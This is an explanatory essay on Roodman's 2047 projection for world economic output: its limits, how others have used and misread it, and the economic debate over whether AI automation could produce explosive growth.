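Even if history is a series of separate eras, growth could still speed up again. Hanson extrapolated from the earlier transitions and concluded that another could come within the next century, with output then doubling every two weeks or faster. In *A note on historical economic growth*, Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky considers this a reasonable best guess but sees no strong reason why successive eras should follow a regular pattern. Hanson's projection is based on even less data than Roodman's, because there have been so few transitions. Karnofsky regards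 the historical record as a reasonable but ambiguous fit with continuous acceleration.

Another approach is to use only recent data. The economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson projected GDP per person a century ahead, using a model built from data on 113 countries between 1900 and 2017. Their ranges are very wide even with that much data, but nothing in the model makes growth speed up as the economy gets larger. Recent data can mislead, since a forecaster in 1700 who used only the previous century would have missed the industrial revolution. But whether a model projects an explosion depends largely on the period chosen. Since 1950 growth has tended to fall as output has risen, so fitting Roodman's equation to those years alone would probably give a B below zero, and therefore no explosion.

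## What does 2047 mean, and how has the date been used and misread?

2047 is the median date at which the fitted equation reaches a singularity, a point where a quantity becomes infinite. Roodman adopts the view of the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who wrote in 2001 that singularities never occur in reality but "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". Classical mechanics works well at everyday speeds but fails near the speed of light. An equation for growth might likewise hold for thousands of years, then fail when something it omits starts to matter.

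He also considers a simpler explanation, that the future may not resemble the past, perhaps because technology can only progress so far. The first moon landing and the first commercial flights of the Boeing 747 were half a century old when he wrote, and aviation had changed far less since then than in the half century before. But he finds it hard to tell a permanent slowdown from a pause that lasts a century.

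Roodman doesn't give a date at which the equation should stop working. The straight line he draws through the historical data passes $500 trillion in 2037 and $30 quadrillion at the start of 2046. To reach $500 trillion by 2037 from about $90 trillion in 2026, the world economy would have to grow by about 17% a year, so the projection becomes hard to believe well before it reaches infinity.

### What the equation leaves out

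The equation treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps, each of which reaches the whole world at once, whereas real inventions take time to spread. Roodman thinks the approximation may be good enough when the economy grows by 1% a year, but perhaps not when it grows by 1% an hour. His simulations of several inputs move forward in short steps of fixed length. They never reach infinity, and stop when the numbers become too large for the computer to store. With delays, output can therefore become enormous but not infinite.

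The model also fixes how people divide output between consumption and various kinds of investment. This assumption matters little while an economy stays close to a steady path. But if output rose tenfold in a few years, people would presumably save, invest and regulate differently, and they might start earlier if they saw the change coming. The equations don't allow for either response.

Production needs energy too, and the sun and the earth's interior supply it at a limited rate. The economists Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and Herman Daly criticised growth theory for ignoring this, and Roodman accepts that the limit effectively caps the output of an economy confined to earth.

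To explore what such a limit could do, Roodman adds natural resources that can grow or shrink to his simulation with several inputs. He had chosen that simulation's starting values so that output would explode around 1800. Resources start out plentiful and renew themselves by 0.1% a year, but production uses them up, which he represents as a negative rate of reinvestment. For thousands of years the economy is so small that resources grow faster than it depletes them, and the extra resources make the explosion happen about a millennium earlier. Then output takes off and depletion overtakes renewal. Output falls to zero because the simulated economy can't produce anything without resources.

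Roodman hopes this scenario is unrealistic. The collapse isn't a forecast either, because he chose the rate of depletion and the simulated people don't change course as their resources run out. But it does answer the objection that any model ending in infinity must be worthless, since adding one exhaustible input removes the infinity and keeps the long acceleration before it.

Roodman therefore reads the result "directionally", as evidence that the world economy tends to move away from steady growth, either upward or downward, which he calls instability. This conclusion is more believable than infinite output but much harder to test, because a boom, a collapse or some complicated path between them would all fit it. Long, steady growth would count against it, but Roodman allows for century-long pauses, so even several more decades of 3% growth wouldn't rule it out.

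### Where AI comes in

The fitted equation has no term for AI, and the 2047 date comes from fitting it to the GWP figures alone.

Roodman brings up AI only when discussing what might lie behind a large change in growth. In the paper's introduction, he calls it a "wild card" that might permanently alter the growth rate. Later he asks how output could become enormous without becoming infinite, and suggests machines that make and carry out plans as well as people do. He adds a stranger possibility, that AI systems might do the economic accounting and include the welfare of artificial minds in GWP. In the blog post, he concludes that if the patterns of long-term history continue, another economic explosion will occur, "the most plausible channel being AI". He also lists AI among the possible causes of a collapse.

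Roodman starts from the possibility of much faster growth and then looks for something that could cause it. He uses no evidence about AI, such as trends in computing power or in the tasks that machines can do, to calculate the 2047 date. The date is therefore not an estimate of when AI will match human abilities or when the "technological singularity" will occur, a popular name for the point at which machines surpass human intelligence and change becomes too fast to foresee.

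### How others used the projection

In a June 2020 Vox newsletter, Dylan Matthews quoted the closing remarks on AI and instability from Roodman's post but gave no year. Matthews wrote that the trend implied "infinite or near-infinite growth over the next few thousand years", although the model's median date was 27 years away. The mistake hardly affected Matthews's conclusion that humanity's best and worst futures are so far apart that influencing the outcome is enormously important.

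Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson examined the projection much more closely in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), which asked whether GWP might grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. Unlike infinite GWP, growth at that rate could happen, but using it as the threshold barely changes the date. In Roodman's model, the median for the first year of 30% growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

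Davidson did not adopt 2043 as his forecast. Roodman's equation overstated current growth, so Davidson built another model that keeps the historical tendency to accelerate but starts from growth of about 3.5%, the average over the previous twenty years. His model delays explosive growth by about 40 years, into the 2080s, and he gave it more weight than Roodman's. He also argued that nobody should rely on models like Roodman's for the period after about 1880, unless AI becomes able to replace human workers.

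In *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, a shorter account of his full report for general readers, Davidson (2021) gave at least a 10% probability that AI would drive annual growth to 30% this century. He multiplied the probability that human-level AI would arrive in time (more than 30%) by the probability that it would then have this effect (more than a third). He also gave at least a 25% probability that growth would slow until the economy doubled only about every 50 years. In the full report, his best guess for the probability of explosive growth by 2100 is about 30%.

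His minimum for AI arriving in time now looks much too cautious. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), AI systems already write most of the code at the companies that build them and are on track to automate most AI research and development within a few years. The chance that such AI would then produce 30% growth is still disputed.

Holden Karnofsky, who prompted Davidson's investigation, used Roodman's post in a series of essays mainly to illustrate accelerating growth. He told readers that it is debated whether past growth followed this pattern, but that there is a case for explosive growth either way. That case doesn't depend on the 2047 date. Part of it is a thought experiment about a machine that can copy people, which would let an economy turn extra output into extra people. Karnofsky says this step is crucial to the acceleration and missing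 from today's world.

Later work on AI and growth relies even less on the date. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) cites Hanson's 2000 paper for the idea that long-run history points to possible explosive growth around the middle of this century, but its main economic support comes from models of what happens when AI automates research or replaces labour. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews many such models and shows that growth could increase dramatically in a range of them.

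### Could AI restart the acceleration?

The main dispute is over Roodman's assumption that higher output leads to more people, which no longer holds in rich countries. From about 1880, people in those countries had fewer children even as their incomes rose, so new ideas made them richer without increasing the population. Davidson argues that this ended the acceleration and is why growth in the richest countries has been roughly constant since 1900.

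If AI could do the work of researchers and other workers, an economy could again turn output into labour, this time by building computers and running more AI on them. More ideas would lead to more AI systems, which would produce more ideas, and growth could become explosive even though ideas are getting harder to find.

The argument depends on fertility being the reason growth stopped accelerating. Research may instead have become so much harder in the twentieth century that the acceleration would have ended anyway. Davidson checked this with several growth models and found that growth would have kept accelerating if population had continued to respond to output, even with the measured fall in research productivity. He still thinks it reasonable to be unsure. The models test whether his explanation is consistent, but they can't show what would actually have happened with higher birth rates.

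In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model the feedback in greater detail, as a network in which research and automation in one sector raise the productivity of research in others. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns to ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years.

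*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) draws an almost exact parallel between efficiency gains in AI and population growth in ordinary growth models. Greater capability lets AI do more kinds of research tasks, while greater efficiency lets the same hardware run more automated researchers. AI progress can't keep accelerating without efficiency gains.

Estimates of how strong the feedback would be depend partly on judgement. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that improvements in software alone would sustain accelerating progress, about 65% for better chip technology alone, and 80% for producing more chips. These estimates are for progress in AI, which could speed up for some time without a comparable rise in GWP.

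Even if Davidson is right about AI, it wouldn't return the economy to Roodman's projected path to 2047. Roodman estimated his parameters from a history in which new workers took many years to grow up, whereas firms can build computers in months and copy software almost immediately. The date of an AI-driven explosion would depend on when AI can replace workers and how quickly growth responds, neither of which is in Roodman's equation.

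### The tasks that machines can't do

Opponents of this view doubt that partial automation would do much for growth, though they don't usually deny that full automation would transform it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the tasks that remain "weak links". For example, computers can invert matrices quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert. The idea draws on another 1993 paper by Michael Kremer, named after the O-ring, the seal that failed when the space shuttle Challenger was destroyed.

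The history of computing is good evidence for this view. A desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet US growth has stayed near 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) asks whether someone in 1970 would have expected growth to stay the same if they had known how cheap computing would become.

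A formula from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* shows how tightly the remaining tasks bind. Suppose AI can do a share α of research tasks in unlimited quantity, and people do the rest. The most research the economy can produce is

L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is human research labour, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. If σ is 0.5, an illustrative value, automating half the tasks raises the limit on research output to four times what people could do alone, because they can all concentrate on the other half. Automating 90% raises it to 100 times, and automating 99% to 10,000 times. Research output stays limited as long as people must do any of the tasks, but the limit rises steeply near the end, so output depends heavily on how fast AI takes over the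 last few.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, try to measure that speed from US history. They estimate that productivity growth in the private business sector after 1950 would have been 87% lower if firms had automated no further tasks. In their simulations, automation generates ideas that lead to further automation. If AI continues the broad pattern of the past, growth speeds up but reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, incomes become infinite around 2060.

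That second result is remarkable in a paper about how weak links restrain growth. The same model gives either a slight acceleration or an explosion within 35 years, depending on which part of the economy is used to project future automation. The historical estimates are based on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement", in which they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each year.

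*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement over AI's economic effects to weak links. But the two sides are quite close on the underlying theory. Jones considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth. Davidson and colleagues account for such bottlenecks and find that they don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. The unresolved question is how long the hardest tasks will take to automate, including physical work and tasks for which people prefer a human.

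Growth figures don't yet show whether AI will cause explosive growth. The IMF forecasts growth of only 3.1% for 2026, while AI is automating much of its own development. But the weak-links argument also implies a delay before any large gains. Past automation is a poor guide if AI can take over new tasks much faster than earlier machines did, so the weak-links argument seems a better reason to expect a delay than to rule out explosive growth. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, similarly concluded that such growth is plausible if AI can broadly replace human labour, but that high confidence in it is unwarranted. It listed regulation and physical bottlenecks among the main uncertainties.

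### Misquotations and corrections

There are few clear examples of people misquoting the projection. Besides the mistaken timescale, the Vox newsletter contains Matthews's own conclusion that the gap between humanity's best and worst futures may be "quite literally infinite". This goes further than Roodman, who says an explosion "wouldn't reach infinity". In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion that contains the newsletter, a commenter summarises Roodman as concluding that an "infinite explosion will occur before 2047 with 50% probability". The fitted equation produces that result, given output in 2019, but Roodman considers infinite output impossible and never assigns it a 50% chance.

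The paper's abstract is easy to misread as a prediction about the world. It describes an explosion as "all but inevitable, in a median year of 2047", but it introduces the claim with "The fit implies". Roodman's blog post is clearer, limiting the same claim to the "mathematical world of the best-fit model". Quoting either passage without its qualification presents a property of the equation as a real-world forecast.

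The abstract also gives only one of the paper's four median dates for GWP, which run from 2041 to 2073. Davidson too gives only 2047 when he introduces the extrapolation, writing that output will "approach infinity by 2047" if the line on Roodman's chart continues. But the line can't confirm the date, because Roodman took 2047 from the random growth model and then measured time on the chart as years remaining until 2047. Any rising straight line on that chart must reach infinity in that year. A similar chart in his paper counts down to 2050, and output on it becomes infinite in 2050. The date is also a median rather than a deadline, so half of the model's simulated paths explode later.

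None of the works described here treats 2047 as a forecast date for AI, though that would be an easy mistake because Roodman discusses both in the same post. None of them presents the date as Open Philanthropy's official forecast either. Roodman states in the paper that "the author alone is responsible" for its views. Open Philanthropy also published Davidson's preference for a later date, and it now warns on the 2020 post that some of the content may be outdated.
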